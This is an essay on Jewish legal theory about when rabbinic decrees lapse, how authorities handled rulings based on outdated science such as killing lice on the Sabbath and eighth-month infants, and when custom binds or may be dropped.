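Rabad also objected that Maimonides made decrees too hard to repeal once their reason had lapsed. He held that a lesser court may then repeal them. His evidence was a decree about the fruit of young vines, which Abraham discusses in *Reasons and Rationales for the Commandments, Lesson 12*.

The owner of a vine had to eat its fourth-year fruit in Jerusalem. If that was too difficult, he could redeem the fruit for money and spend the money on food there. The sages required owners within a day's walk of the city, as far as Lod in the west and the Jordan in the east, to bring the fruit itself. Yohanan explained that they wanted "to adorn the markets of Jerusalem with fruit" (Beitzah 5a, in Sefaria's translation).

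Eliezer ben Hyrcanus had such a vineyard east of Lod. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, he wanted to give up the fruit to the poor instead of carrying it to a ruined city. His students told him he didn't need to, because his colleagues had already voted to permit redemption. The Talmud identifies these colleagues as Yohanan ben Zakkai, Eliezer's teacher, who led the sages after the destruction. Eliezer, a leading scholar, had apparently assumed that the decree was still in force even though Jerusalem no longer had markets to fill.

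Rav Joseph concluded that a rabbinic decree had needed a vote to end it. He was arguing about whether an egg laid on the first day of the New Year festival may be eaten on the second. In Temple times, witnesses to the new moon once arrived so late that the Levites sang the wrong psalm. The court then stopped accepting testimony after mid-afternoon, and if witnesses came later, people kept both that day and the next as holy. The two days counted as one long day, so an egg laid on the first was still forbidden on the second. After the Temple was destroyed, Yohanan ben Zakkai let witnesses testify all day again.

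Rabbah thought this made the egg permissible. Joseph disagreed, because anything a court has established by vote requires another vote to permit. He found the principle in the story of Sinai, where the men had to keep away from their wives for three days. The ban would have expired anyway, yet God expressly told them to return to their tents. The fruit case showed that the same rule applies to rabbinic law.

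Abaye accepted the principle but denied that it covered the egg, because no court had voted about eggs (Sefaria, Beitzah 5b). He argued that the restriction followed from the rule about testimony and ended when that rule did.

Other Amoraim kept the egg forbidden because the Temple might soon be rebuilt and the old rule about testimony might return. People who had eaten such eggs the year before would then go on eating them. The court could keep track of a change in its own rules about witnesses, but everyone handles eggs, and ordinary people might miss a change in the rule about them.

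Joseph's principle requires a vote but does not settle who may hold it. Rabad pointed out that Yohanan ben Zakkai ended the decree about fruit although he was not as great as the sages who had made it. This is a good objection, because Maimonides' defenders can answer it only by supposing that Yohanan's court was greater or that something in the original decree made it easier to end, and nothing in the passage suggests either. The Sinai story helps neither side, since God both imposed the ban and lifted it.

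Asher ben Jehiel went further than Rabad. In *A Decree Whose Reason No Longer Applies*, Abraham cites a responsum in which Asher rules that a decree is simply void once its reason has certainly gone. To explain the opposing view, that the decree still binds, Abraham suggests that the sages wanted to strengthen the standing of rabbinic decrees. Some rabbis argue that a decree may have hidden reasons besides the known one, but Abraham rejects this unless something about the decree does not fit the known reason.

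### Water without snakes

The Tosafists had no Sanhedrin either, but they often treated Talmudic prohibitions as lapsed. Kadosh examines three examples in *Revoking Rabbinic Law*, and in each, Maimonides held that the prohibition was still binding.

In the best-known example, the Mishnah (Terumot 8:4) forbids certain drinks that someone has left uncovered, because a snake may have put venom in them. The Tosafists permitted these drinks where snakes were uncommon, as they discuss in a comment on Beitzah 6a, a passage about burying the dead on the second day of a festival.

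Jews could normally bury their dead on the second day of a festival, but Ravina warned against it in Persia. Officials there forced Jews to work except on festivals, and if they saw a burial they might conclude that Jews could work on those days too. The Tosafists wrote that no new vote was needed to lift this prohibition, because the concern behind it had passed. They said the same of the prohibition on drinking water left uncovered. Jacob Tam still forbade Jews to perform burials on the second day.

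Abraham explains the argument by comparing the prohibition to a pit in a road. Drivers go around the pit until the city fills it in, then drive straight on without waiting for a vote. The ban on poultry with milk also began with a concern, but a court turned it into law, so people must keep it even if the concern disappears.

This explanation fits the burials better than the water. Abraham quotes the Tosafists as permitting the water even though a vote had established the ban. If a vote did establish it, the sages had made a law about the water and not merely pointed out a danger.

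Another defense, from the responsa collection *Avnei Nezer*, is that the original decree never covered places without snakes, as Daf Notes' *decree when reason no longer applies* (2008) describes. Someone who drinks uncovered water there is therefore not repealing anything and needs no court.

According to Torah Clarity (2018), Yom Tov of Seville made a similar argument about a different requirement. He wrote that the original decree contained a clause limiting it to the conditions of the time. This implies that most decrees had no such clause and do not lapse by themselves.

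The Talmud contains a precedent for reading an unstated condition into a decree. Rabban Gamaliel's court had annulled a restriction that the schools of Shammai and Hillel had placed on farm work before the Sabbatical year, when the land must rest. In Sefaria's *Moed Katan 3b*, one Amora asks another how the court could do this without being greater than the two schools. After some hesitation, the other suggests that the schools had agreed from the start that anyone who wished to annul the rule could do so. He cites no record of this agreement, and a judge who may assume such conditions without evidence can set aside almost any decree.

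### Clapping and dancing

The Mishnah also forbids clapping and dancing on the Sabbath and festivals. Rashi explained that the ban was meant to keep people from repairing musical instruments. The Tosafists (Beitzah 30a, in Sefaria's translation) wrote that the decree had made sense when people were experts at making instruments, but that their own contemporaries were not and so could clap and dance.

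According to Dafyomi.co.il's summary of his commentary, Caro objected that under Joseph's principle a decree does not lapse with its reason, and then cited the Tosafists' comparison with uncovered drinks. His code keeps the ban. Joseph Colon reported that Jews nevertheless danced on Simchat Torah, the festival that celebrates the Torah, and that elderly scholars joined in.

A writer in The Jewish Link calls the Tosafists' leniency "no less than shocking". Maimonides, Alfasi, Asher and others all repeated the ban, and people today can tune an instrument. Peninei Halakha's *Clapping and Dancing* reports the same objection, since tightening a guitar string counts as fixing the guitar. It also gives a better argument for leniency, from Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, that does not depend on how skilled anyone is. Epstein thought that in the sages' time people brought out instruments whenever they danced,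 whereas many people now dance without any and so have nothing to repair.

### Whether the distinction holds

Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority, distinguished more precisely between lapsed decrees and inapplicable ones. He was discussing the ban on giving a gentile a gift on the gentile's festival, which the sages had imposed because the man might thank his idol for it. Nissim explained the Tosafists' leniency by saying that a new vote is necessary only if the prohibition once had a reason that later ceased to apply, not if it never had one. On this view, even in Talmudic times the ban would not have covered a gentile who worshipped no idols.

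Nissim's test explains why the fruit needed a vote and the water did not. The sages who made the decree about fruit had vineyards like Eliezer's in mind, and Jerusalem had markets at the time, so the reason for the decree applied to his vineyard and later ceased to apply. But there were presumably always some places without dangerous snakes, and people there could say that the ban on the water had never applied to them.

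Dancing is harder to explain this way. Many people in Talmudic times must have been unable to repair a flute, but the Mishnah doesn't exempt them from the ban on dancing. The Tosafists therefore have to consider the skills of a whole society rather than those of each dancer. But if the decree never covered a whole society in new conditions, one could say the same of Jerusalem after 70, because the sages had legislated for a city with markets and the ruined city had none. Yohanan ben Zakkai would then not have needed a vote to repeal the decree, yet the Talmud infers that he did.

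The test also requires a judge to know whether the sages wanted a decree to apply only where its reason does, and often they did not. They forbade reading by an oil lamp on the Sabbath because the reader might tilt it to make it burn better, and the ban applies even if the lamp hangs two stories up, out of reach. In one story, Rabbi Ishmael trusted himself to read without touching the lamp, and then tilted it or nearly did. Yet later authorities let a person read if someone else is watching him. Abraham sees no justification for that exception unless the sages themselves intended it.

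The ban on gentile cheese raises a similar difficulty. Most medieval authorities thought the sages banned it because gentiles curdled the milk with the stomachs of animals that Jews may not eat, as a lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion explains. That is no longer the usual method. Yet Caro's code forbids gentile cheese even if the maker curdled it with plants.

Abraham thinks judges should assume a uniform ban only where the sages clearly meant one. But he acknowledges in *Changes in Halakha, Lesson 8* that there is no sharp line between a formal enactment and a response to a danger.

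The Tosafists sometimes relaxed a decree because of hardship, without claiming that it had never applied. The Talmud restricts the sale of certain animals to gentiles, but they permitted it because Jews no longer lived close together in large numbers. A man with an animal he did not need might find no Jewish buyer and lose its value. They also defended lending to gentiles at interest, partly because kings and nobles taxed the Jews heavily and Jews could not earn a living without trading with their neighbors. Abraham, who writes that "life is stronger than the rules", points out that such hardship does not show what the original decree meant.

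## When a ruling rests on facts now known to be wrong

The sages made vineyard owners bring their fruit to Jerusalem because the city had markets to fill, and that reason disappeared only later. Other Talmudic rulings depend on beliefs about animals, bodies and diseases that were probably never true. For example, the Talmud permits killing lice on the Sabbath because lice supposedly do not reproduce.

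Many rabbis have dealt with such rulings by saying that nature has changed (nishtaneh ha-teva). On this view, the sages correctly described the animals and people of their own time, but both have since changed. A judge can then rule by what he observes today without saying the sages were wrong.

### The claim that nature has changed

The Tosafists suggested that nature might have changed since the Talmud's time when they discussed fish, lungs and cows, as Hoffman explains in *Five Ways of Reading a Gemara That No Longer Matches the World*. The Talmud recommends eating a certain fish when it has nearly gone bad, but the Tosafists reported that people of their time thought this dangerous. They compared this change to the Talmud's medical remedies, which no longer worked. They also found that all their cattle had an extra lobe of the lung, which the Talmud treats as unusual.

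The Talmud presumes that a cow under three has never calved, so if a Jew buys such a cow from a gentile, its next calf counts as a firstborn and belongs to a priest. The Tosafists regularly saw two-year-old cows give birth, so a priest who wanted the calf would have to prove that it was the first. Jacob Emden later objected that early births are rare and that the law follows the majority of cases. But nature may really have changed in this case, because breeding and better feeding can lower the age at which cows first calve.

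Isserles used the claim to help certain widows. If a man dies without children, his brother must either marry the widow or formally release her to marry someone else. A baby born after the husband's death frees her even if it soon dies, but Caro's code required certainty that she had carried it for nine full months. According to Dafyomi.co.il, Isserles wrote that nature has changed and that one day into the ninth month is enough. Daf Notes (2007) connects his ruling with a responsum by the fifteenth-century authority Solomon Duran, who reported that the Tosafists had already noticed this change. Some later authorities still required the brother's release, which a widow may be unable to obtain.

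The Magen Avraham commentary used the same argument to drop two of the health rules in Caro's code. Caro told people to wash their hands between fish and meat, because the combination was dangerous, and to eat salt after a meal to prevent bad breath and illness. Rabbi Manning's *Winds of Change*, a collection of sources for a class, points out that the commentary appeared only about a century after the code. Its author probably disagreed with Caro about whether the Talmud's dangers still existed, rather than believing that human bodies had changed in the meantime.

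Some rabbis may have used the phrase "nature has changed" without believing it literally. Moshe Feinstein wrote that nature had changed, but his son-in-law Moshe Tendler maintained that he meant our understanding of nature had changed, according to On the Main Line's *On nishtana hateva* (2005). Michael Abraham's lecture *Changes in Halakha, Lesson 8*, discussing the Israeli rabbi Neria Gutel's book on the subject, calls the phrase a "polite expression" for the sages' lack of scientific knowledge. The difference matters legally because the old ruling was correct in its time if nature changed, but was based on a mistake from the beginning if only our understanding did.

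### Other responses to outdated science

Rabbis who do not think that nature changed have reached opposite conclusions about the law:

| Response | Effect on the old ruling | Who has held it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature has changed | It can change | The Tosafists, Isserles and the Magen Avraham; the Hazon Ish on premature babies |
| The sages were mistaken | It changes | Isaac Lampronti on lice; Michael Abraham |
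| The ruling is right, and only the stated reason was wrong | It stands | Moshe Tendler on lice |
| The science is wrong | It stands | Judah Briel on lice; Solomon ibn Adret on fatal defects in animals |
| An earlier period fixed the law, whatever the facts are now | It stands | Moses Samuel Glasner; the Hazon Ish and Feinstein on fatal defects |
| The sages were not making a biological claim | It stands | Moshe Meiselman, a contemporary rabbi |

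Accepting that the Talmudic sages (Chazal) made scientific mistakes leaves open whether their rulings still bind. Maimonides' son Abraham wrote that the sages were not infallible in medicine and natural science and could rely on the best knowledge of their day. Samson Raphael Hirsch, a leading German Orthodox rabbi, defended them in an 1876 letter that appears in Hadran's *When Chazal’s Science Does Not Match our Own* (2026). The Mishnah discusses a mouse that is half flesh and half earth, and rules that touching the flesh makes a person impure but touching the earth does not. Hirsch asked readers to imagine that a naturalist like Alexander von Humboldt had reported such an animal and everyone believed him. The sages' job would have been to work out the animal's legal status, not to travel abroad to check that it existed. A ruling of this kind can remain valid even if the animal does not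 exist.

Natan Slifkin, the rabbi who denied that earlier scholars' superiority is an axiom, wrote that the belief about lice was mistaken but had no effect on the law. He recalls in Rationalist Judaism's *Here Comes Lice Day!* (2013) that most leading strictly Orthodox authorities in 2004–05 considered this view heretical, or at least forbidden to express. Hoffman thinks a Jew may choose the approach he finds most convincing, but is himself hesitant about the view that the sages were wrong.

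In the lecture *Thought of Halakha*, Michael Abraham considers a law based on a factual error void, with no need for repeal, because it was never valid. He distinguishes it from a decree whose reason was once correct but no longer applies, which may need a formal repeal.

This argument requires knowing which belief a ruling depends on. A questioner in Abraham's *Changes in Jewish Law* pointed out that even a stated reason can have several interpretations. He cited Gedaliah Nadel, an Israeli rabbi, who thought that the rule about lice was based on psychology, not biology. If Nadel was right, a discovery about how lice reproduce would not affect the rule.

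### The infant born in the eighth month

The Talmud lets people break the Sabbath for a baby born in the seventh month of pregnancy but not for one born in the eighth. It says an eighth-month baby is like a stone, which people may not move on the Sabbath. His mother may bend over and nurse him, but only because it would be dangerous for her not to.

The belief that seventh-month babies can survive and eighth-month babies cannot was common in the ancient world. Talmudology's *Yevamot 80a ~ The Premature Child is like a Stone* explains that it appears in the writings of Hippocrates. Aristotle was more skeptical. He wrote that eighth-month babies lived in Egypt, and that when one survived in Greece, the mother tended to think she had miscounted the months.

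Jewish law explained survivors in a similar way. Maimonides ruled that if an eighth-month baby has fully formed hair and nails, people should assume that he was ready to be born in the seventh month and came late, according to OU Torah's *565. Premature Infants*. They may then carry and circumcise him on the Sabbath. Because a healthy eighth-month baby counted as a seventh-month baby, his survival was not evidence against the rule. Some authorities in the Tosafists' time questioned the rule, arguing that nobody could be sure in which month of pregnancy a baby had been born.

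Rabbis today require people to break the Sabbath to care for babies born in the eighth month of pregnancy. *Shavua Matters Yevamos 80* reports that when modern medicine first made it possible to save these babies, many scholars still refused to break the Sabbath for them because Caro's code forbids it. The Hazon Ish told one scholar that such babies must receive care even if this means breaking the Sabbath. He also wrote that giving up on a baby with developed hair and nails was a mistake, since even the old rule recognized that such a baby might live. He added that nature seemed to have changed, and that babies who once finished developing in seven months might now take eight.

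Two other twentieth-century authorities reached the same result without saying that nature had changed. Yitzchak Weiss thought that eighth-month babies were still weaker than others but that doctors could now help them survive. Shmuel Wosner asked how anyone could ignore the thousands of children who had come out of incubators alive. He argued that the Talmud forbade moving such a baby because there was no hope for him, so its own principles now required saving him.

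Manning gives a survival rate of 95 percent at 36 weeks. A British study by Draper and colleagues (1999), which Talmudology cites, put survival at 38 to 90 percent for babies born at seven months and 50 to 98 percent for those born at eight, depending on birth weight. Babies born at eight months do better than those born at seven, the opposite of what the Talmud assumed. These figures don't cover antiquity, but there is no good evidence that the order was ever reversed. Weiss's explanation is more plausible than the Hazon Ish's suggestion about nature, though medical progress alone doesn't explain why the ancients thought seventh-month babies did better.

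The choice of explanation hardly matters for the Sabbath ruling, because Maimonides rules in his code that even a possible danger to life overrides the Sabbath (Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath*). So a rabbi who doubts the doctors must still save the baby if there is a reasonable chance they are right.

### Killing lice on the Sabbath

Talmudology's *Shabbat 12a ~ Killing Lice and Spontaneous Generation* recounts that the House of Shammai forbade killing lice on the Sabbath and the House of Hillel permitted it. Several Amoraim later did so, and Rav Nachman told his daughters to kill the lice on the comb so that he could hear the sound.

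The Talmud's explanation begins with the Tabernacle, the portable sanctuary in the desert. The Israelites killed rams for its coverings, and the rabbis derived the Sabbath ban on killing animals from this work. Rams reproduce, so the ban covers only animals that reproduce. Rashi explained that lice grow from human flesh rather than reproducing, and Maimonides thought they come from sweat. People commonly believed in spontaneous generation, the idea that some animals arise from nonliving or decaying matter, from Aristotle's time until well into the modern period.

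In 1668 the Italian physician Francesco Redi published experiments with meat and cheese in wide-mouthed flasks. He concluded that rotting material only gives animals a place to lay their eggs and food for their young, and does not itself produce worms. Isaac Lampronti (1679–1756), a rabbi and Padua-trained physician in Ferrara, probably knew this work, according to Ruderman's *Jewish Thought and Scientific Discovery in Early Modern Europe* (1995). Lampronti wrote in his encyclopedia of Jewish law that every living thing comes from an egg, so a careful person should kill neither fleas nor lice on the Sabbath. He thought the sages might have changed their minds if they had heard the proofs.

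Lampronti asked his former teacher Judah Briel, a rabbi in Mantua, to confirm this, but Briel refused. He wrote that nobody should change rules that rest on ancestral tradition because of research by gentile scholars, who understood only the surface of nature. He gave two examples of the sages' superior knowledge. One was the evil eye, which he considered real though many gentile scholars denied it. The other was a Talmudic dispute about whether the heavenly spheres or the stars move. The sages had conceded that the gentile scholars were right, but Briel thought that Copernicus had since proved the sages' original opinion correct, so they should never have given in.

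Lampronti drew the opposite conclusion from the concession. He argued that if the sages had received their astronomy by tradition, they would not have abandoned it when gentile scholars disagreed, so they must have relied on their own reasoning, which could be wrong. He also doubted that astronomers had settled the matter in favor of Copernicus. Since the evidence about lice at least raised a doubt, he thought people should follow the stricter view.

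Lampronti has the better argument about the astronomy. Even if Copernicus had vindicated the sages, the Talmud would still show them changing their minds in response to outside evidence. But Lampronti did not apply his method consistently. The Talmud says that a person's kidneys give advice, one urging good and the other evil. Physicians knew nothing of this, but Lampronti defended it because Scripture also associates the kidneys with counsel. He explained that the sages sometimes repeated the science of their day and sometimes knew hidden facts by tradition, but he gave no clear test for telling which.

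Glasner went further than Lampronti in having no doubt that the sages would have forbidden killing lice if they had known modern biology. Yet he thought that writing down the oral law had frozen it, and he held that later generations may not change it even to make it stricter. He therefore accepted the ruling in Caro's code that killing lice is permitted.

Yosef Kafih, a twentieth-century Yemenite authority, agreed with Lampronti in practice. He wrote that people should avoid killing insects on the Sabbath unless they are harmful, since this stricter practice permits nothing the sages forbade. AishDas, a contemporary Orthodox group, also argues that the law has to change and that a change toward strictness is easier to accept. But Michael Abraham says in *Killing a Louse on the Sabbath* that current science decides the question, regardless of whether the result is lenient or strict.

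Tendler defended the permission by separating it from its biological explanation. The Talmud gives this some support, because it quotes the House of Hillel's ruling without a reason and gives the explanation about reproduction elsewhere. A reader of Hoffman's article defended the permission differently, arguing that the law ignores what the naked eye cannot see and that the sages could not see lice until after they hatched. But the Talmud quotes a saying about "the eggs of lice", and has to explain that this is the name of a species.

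### Fatal defects in animals

The Talmud forbids adding to the sages' list of fatal defects (tereifot), which make an animal forbidden as food. Maimonides ruled that people may eat an animal with an unlisted condition even if medicine shows that it will die. He also ruled that an animal with a listed defect is still forbidden even if medicine shows that it may live, because "you have nothing but what the Sages named". He based this on the biblical command to follow the court's instruction (Deuteronomy 17:11).

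Maimonides expected people to obey the sages' list of fatal defects even if they knew that a particular defect was not fatal, so he was not defending the sages' medicine. In Glasner's reading of one responsum, Solomon ibn Adret was so sure of the sages' tradition that he was willing to deny what everyone could see. Both men kept the list, but only ibn Adret's position depends on whether the observations are correct.

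The Hazon Ish accepted that some animals with defects classed as fatal could now survive, but argued that the conditions of one period had fixed the law permanently. The Talmud describes two thousand years of history as the age of Torah, which by its reckoning ended soon after Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah. The Hazon Ish held that God left the sages of that age to determine which defects were fatal, and that their decisions bind all later generations. Feinstein held that the law was fixed earlier, when God gave its details at Sinai, so an animal with a listed defect remains forbidden even if it would live today.

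Glasner pointed out that courts trying a killer relied on the physicians of their own time, not on this list, to determine whether the victim's wound was curable. Judges could therefore follow current medicine in a murder trial but ignore it when ruling on meat, although both rulings depended on whether an injury was fatal.

### Why some rulings changed

David of Karlin, a Lithuanian rabbi, suggested that rules based on tradition or on biblical verses cannot change, but rules that the sages inferred from nature as they knew it can. This distinction is easy to apply to the eighth-month baby, and to fatal defects if the list came from Sinai, as Feinstein believed. It is harder to apply to lice, because the permission to kill them on the Sabbath combines a lesson from the biblical Tabernacle with a mistaken belief about insects.

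Danger to life explains more, because if rabbis wrongly trust the doctors about a premature baby, someone breaks the Sabbath unnecessarily, but if they wrongly distrust them, the baby dies. Rabbis have been less willing to accept medical evidence that something is safe. In the nineteenth century, doctors said that sucking blood from a circumcision wound, which the Talmud requires for the baby's safety, was no longer necessary. Moses Schick, a Hungarian authority, rejected this advice, partly because he thought the sages had been more careful about danger than the doctors were. There are exceptions, such as Caro's ruling against heating water on the Sabbath to wash a newly circumcised baby. The Talmud had allowed this, but Caro forbade it because babies no longer seemed to need it.

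Rabbis also find it easier to change a law when the result is stricter. The Talmud says that women commonly menstruate during the first three months of pregnancy but not for 24 months while nursing. Today women normally do not menstruate during pregnancy but often do while nursing. Feinstein was inclined to be strict with nursing mothers because of the new facts, but many authorities still followed the Talmud's description and remained strict about early pregnancy.

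Rulings do not always follow this preference for strictness. Jewish law lets a woman attribute a small bloodstain to a crushed louse, so that it does not make her ritually impure. According to Glasner, the responsa collection *Me'il Tzedakah* observed that a louse contains less than a quarter as much blood as the permitted stain. The rabbis kept the leniency anyway and supposed that lice had become much smaller. Maimonides' rule about fatal defects is also lenient when an animal has a deadly disease not on the list.

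A fixed list is especially hard to revise because butchers can check an animal against a list that never changes, while a rule based on veterinary science would change with each new treatment. Glasner cited the *Sefer ha-Chinukh* for the view that it is better to tolerate one legal error than to bring down the whole legal structure. He also conceded that today's scientific consensus is not absolute truth and that a more enlightened generation might overturn it.

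Tirza Kelman, a contemporary scholar of Jewish law, makes a similar argument without defending the sages' science. She writes that fallible people have always made the law, so discovering a mistake does not by itself cancel their decision. A generation that revises the law to match its own view of the truth will have limitations too. Kelman accepts that the law develops, but thinks scholars should change it through legal arguments, not merely by pointing to its historical background. Weiss and Wosner did this for premature babies by applying the existing duty to save life to new medical facts.

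Neria Gutel's book *The Changing of Natural Realities in Jewish Law* collects a great many precedents and distinctions. Abraham relies on it heavily but objects to its caution. He says Gutel shows that almost anything can be done, then warns against doing it except under conditions that will not arise in the foreseeable future. Abraham thinks that if earlier authorities could invent such distinctions when they needed them, rabbis today may do the same. But with so many distinctions available, a rabbi can justify keeping or changing almost any ruling. The consequences of a mistake therefore explain why particular rulings changed better than the distinctions do.

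## When custom binds and when it may be dropped

Some practices bind Jews even though no court enacted them and no scholar derived them from a verse. In the best-known Talmudic example (Pesahim 50b), the people of Beit She'an did not travel from Tyre to the market in Sidon on Fridays, because they wanted the time to prepare for the Sabbath. Their children asked Yohanan to release them from the custom, saying that they, unlike their fathers, could not afford to miss market day. He refused, saying that their fathers had already accepted the custom, and quoted Proverbs 1:8, "do not abandon your mother's teaching" (Sefaria's translation).

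The children argued only that they were poorer than their fathers, not that the custom was a mistake, and Yohanan rejected the argument. A custom like this can be harder to end than a decree. Maimonides lets a greater court repeal a custom that a high court instituted, but no court had instituted this one.

### Three theories of why custom binds

One theory treats a custom as a kind of vow. The Talmud says that if people treat something permitted as forbidden, nobody may permit it in front of them, and it cites the biblical command not to break one's word (Nedarim 15a). Nissim of Gerona thought that breaking such a custom violates only rabbinic law, because the person never spoke a vow, but Moses Sofer thought it violates Torah law. According to Torah Musings' *The Role and Challenges of Minhag in the 21st Century*, doing something once can bind a person who means to continue, though some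 authorities look for three repetitions.

A vow normally binds only the person who makes it, so it is hard to explain an inherited custom as a vow. Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Pesachim.4.1* discusses the people of Mesha, whose ancestors had stopped traveling by sea. Judah ha-Nasi told them to keep the custom. The Talmud asks why they could not seek release, as people do from vows, and suggests that it was because their ancestors had made the vow. It objects that the descendants should then be free without any release. Rabbi Hanania explains that Judah's own teacher had forbidden sea travel anyway, which justifies the ruling but leaves the objection unanswered.

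A second theory bases custom on acceptance by the community. Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority, wrote that the inhabitants of a city can bind their descendants, as the Israelites did when they accepted the Torah. They can do this without a formal decision, by keeping a practice as a safeguard. This theory explains Yohanan's answer better, but why a past generation should have this power is as unclear here as it is for the Talmud.

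It also leaves open whether a custom belongs to a place or to a group of people. Nissim held that someone who moves away for good has to keep only the customs of his new home. Maimonides implied that he must keep the old ones too.

On the third theory, a custom is evidence of an ancient ruling that people have forgotten. Hillel had to decide what people should do if they had forgotten to bring their slaughtering knives to the Temple before the Sabbath, and that Sabbath was the eve of Passover. He said to leave it to the people, because "if they are not prophets, they are still the children of prophets". The next day they arrived with the knives stuck in their lambs' wool or between their goats' horns, and Hillel remembered that his teachers had taught this practice.

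Alfasi and Nachmanides adopted this third theory. Menachem Elon, in Herr and Elon's encyclopedia article *Minhag*, accepts that some customs began as rulings but thinks the public can also create law. His best evidence is commercial custom, which can contradict the known law and so is unlikely to have come from it.

### "Custom annuls the law"

The Jerusalem Talmud uses the phrase "custom annuls the law" in two places, one of which concerns the hours of hired workers. Beth Din of America's *Minhag Ha-Sochrim* explains that by law the working day runs from sunrise to nightfall. But under the Mishnah, an employer may not make his workers start early or finish late where that is not the custom. The Mishnah's principle is that "everything should follow local custom", as translated in Posen Library's *Supervising Agricultural Workers*.

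The other passage concerns the ceremony that frees a childless widow from marrying her husband's brother, in which she removes the brother's shoe. It says that if the prophet Elijah came and ruled out a sandal, people should not listen to him, because they have always used sandals. The Mishnah already permits a sandal, so *A Critique of Solomon B. Freehof's Concept of Minhag* reads the passage as protecting a lawful practice against a new ruling, and Elon reads it in much the same way. Otherwise the passage would seem to make a much larger claim for custom, since the ceremony is not a matter of money.

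Most authorities limit this power to civil matters. Two parties may contract out of the Torah's rules about money, so a whole community may do so in advance, but nobody can contract out of a ritual prohibition such as the ban on pork. Solomon Duran warned that if custom could permit one forbidden thing, people could repeal the prohibitions one by one until nothing was left of the Torah. Custom can, however, add a ritual prohibition, and it can sometimes decide between two existing opinions, even in favor of the lenient one.

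Not everyone has respected this limit. In the eighth century, Yehudai Gaon wrote to the Jews of the Land of Israel urging them to give up practices that had begun under persecution and contradicted the law. They replied that custom annuls the law.

Authorities have applied this principle widely in commerce. By law, a buyer of wine had to move the barrel before he owned it, but where merchants customarily closed a sale by marking the barrel, the mark was enough. Later authorities extended this to handshakes and the delivery of a key. Asher ben Jehiel refused to extend it to sales by word of mouth, which he called a bad custom because the parties did nothing to show they had made up their minds. Most later authorities disagreed with him.

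A custom of this kind binds only if it is widespread, frequent and clear. In 1945 Ben-Zion Uziel, a chief rabbi of Palestine, would not base severance pay on custom because only some employers paid it. About ten years later, a rabbinical court found that the practice had spread throughout the country and ordered employers to pay.

Custom in civil matters can also affect a person's family status. In Alexandria, some men carried off and married women who were betrothed to others. Betrothal already creates a marriage bond in Jewish law, so the sages wanted to declare the children of these unions illegitimate. Hillel found that the local contracts said "upon entering the bridal canopy, you are my wife", so the first betrothal had not yet taken effect and the children were legitimate. *The Halakha and Its Relationship to Social Reality* (1973) cites Solomon ibn Adret's explanation that Hillel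 had looked at other women's contracts and applied the customary clause even to mothers whose own contracts lacked it.

Even in civil matters, custom has limits. Ibn Adret would not recognize a custom of leaving a shared courtyard without a partition, because neighbors may waive monetary claims but not the rules of modesty.

### Mistaken customs

A mistaken custom (minhag ta'ut) does not bind. The Jerusalem Talmud's test is whether the person knew that the thing he avoids is permitted. If he thought the law forbade it, a scholar he asks will permit it. If he knew it was permitted and chose to be strict, the scholar will not.

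Beit She'an had one custom that remained binding and one that could be dropped. Its people did not go to market on Fridays, though they knew they were allowed to, so their children had to stay home too. They also tithed their produce, but Judah ha-Nasi told them they could stop. According to an answer that Asher quotes, they had wrongly thought that the town legally counted as part of the Land of Israel, where tithing is a duty. AllDaf's *One May Not Permit What People Consider to Be Forbidden* presents the two cases together.

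Some customs are objectionable because they lead people to break the law. The people of Hozai set aside a priest's portion from rice dough, although the duty applies only to grain. Rav Joseph wanted a non-priest to eat the portion in front of them to show that it was not sacred. Rav Ashi thought that whether to correct the custom this way or tolerate it depended on what they usually ate. If they ate mostly rice, the demonstration might make them forget the duty. If they ate mostly grain, they needed the demonstration, because otherwise they might set aside rice on behalf of grain and then eat bread from which nobody had taken a valid portion (Hadran's *Pesachim 51*).

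A third objection is that the custom has no source. Tractate Soferim, a post-Talmudic work, compares a custom without support in the Torah to an error of judgment. Jacob Tam ridiculed people who counted a boy toward the prayer quorum if he held a copy of the Pentateuch, asking whether a Pentateuch was a man. This objection is hard to apply strictly because many accepted customs have no written source. *Minhag and Halakhah* argues that customs have authority because people observe them, not because scholars derive them. On that view, a missing source matters little unless the custom also conflicts with the law.

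The Jerusalem Talmud also rejects some customs simply because they are unreasonable. It accepts women's custom of not working on Saturday night until prayers end, but not for the whole evening. Rabbi Immi cursed the fishermen of Tiberias for refusing to fish during the middle days of festivals, which left the town without fresh fish and spoiled the holiday.

### Whether release is necessary

Asher and ibn Adret disagreed about how a person stops keeping a strict practice:

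| Why the person was strict | Asher ben Jehiel | Solomon ibn Adret |
|---|---|---|
| He thought the law required it | He may simply stop | He needs release, as from a vow |
| He knew it was optional and wanted a safeguard | He needs release, as from a vow | He can never stop |

Ibn Adret reasoned that someone who knowingly adopts a safeguard has accepted it like a Torah prohibition, so no scholar can cancel it. Caro's code gives both this opinion and Asher's, and Isserles adds that the practice is to follow Asher's.

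Descendants may not know why the practice began. Caro held that if the ancestors knew they were being strict and their children came to think the practice was the law, the children need release. The children do not need release if the ancestors themselves mistook the practice for law from the start.

Hezekiah da Silva, who wrote the *Peri Hadash* in the seventeenth century, asked whether the person was bound at all. He cited a ruling by Joseph ibn Ezra that a community can bind its descendants but a father cannot bind his son. As proof, ibn Ezra cited the Talmudic sage Mar Ukva, who waited only until the next meal to eat cheese after meat, although his father waited a full day. A son who never adopted the practice therefore needs no release. Hayyim ibn Attar disagreed, partly because he read "Beishan" in Yohanan's case as the name of a man, not a town.

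*PEH137*, in the Pri Ets Haim Amsterdam Responsa, reports a 1738 Amsterdam case about a man's children who had gladly kept his pious practices for years after his death. They feared that these practices would cause quarrels when they married. The physician David de Meza ruled that they could have the voluntary practices annulled, and could drop without annulment any they had believed to be obligatory.

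### The second festival day

While the court in the Land of Israel still fixed each month by witnesses to the new moon, distant communities often did not learn the chosen day in time, so they kept two days of each festival to be safe. After Jews adopted a calculated calendar, traditionally in the fourth century, everyone knew the right day. The Talmud explains that people elsewhere still keep two days because sages in the Land of Israel had sent word to be careful with their ancestors' custom (Beitzah 4b). Their reason was that a government might one day issue a decree against the Jews, who would then get the dates wrong.

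The two-day practice arose from a real doubt, so it was not a mistaken custom. Once the doubt was gone, the custom needed a new reason, and the sages gave one in their message. If persecution ever cut Jews off from the calendar, communities that kept two days would be less likely to miss the right one. That danger is remote now that anyone can look up the dates for centuries ahead, so the argument for keeping the second day depends mostly on the authority of the message and on long acceptance.

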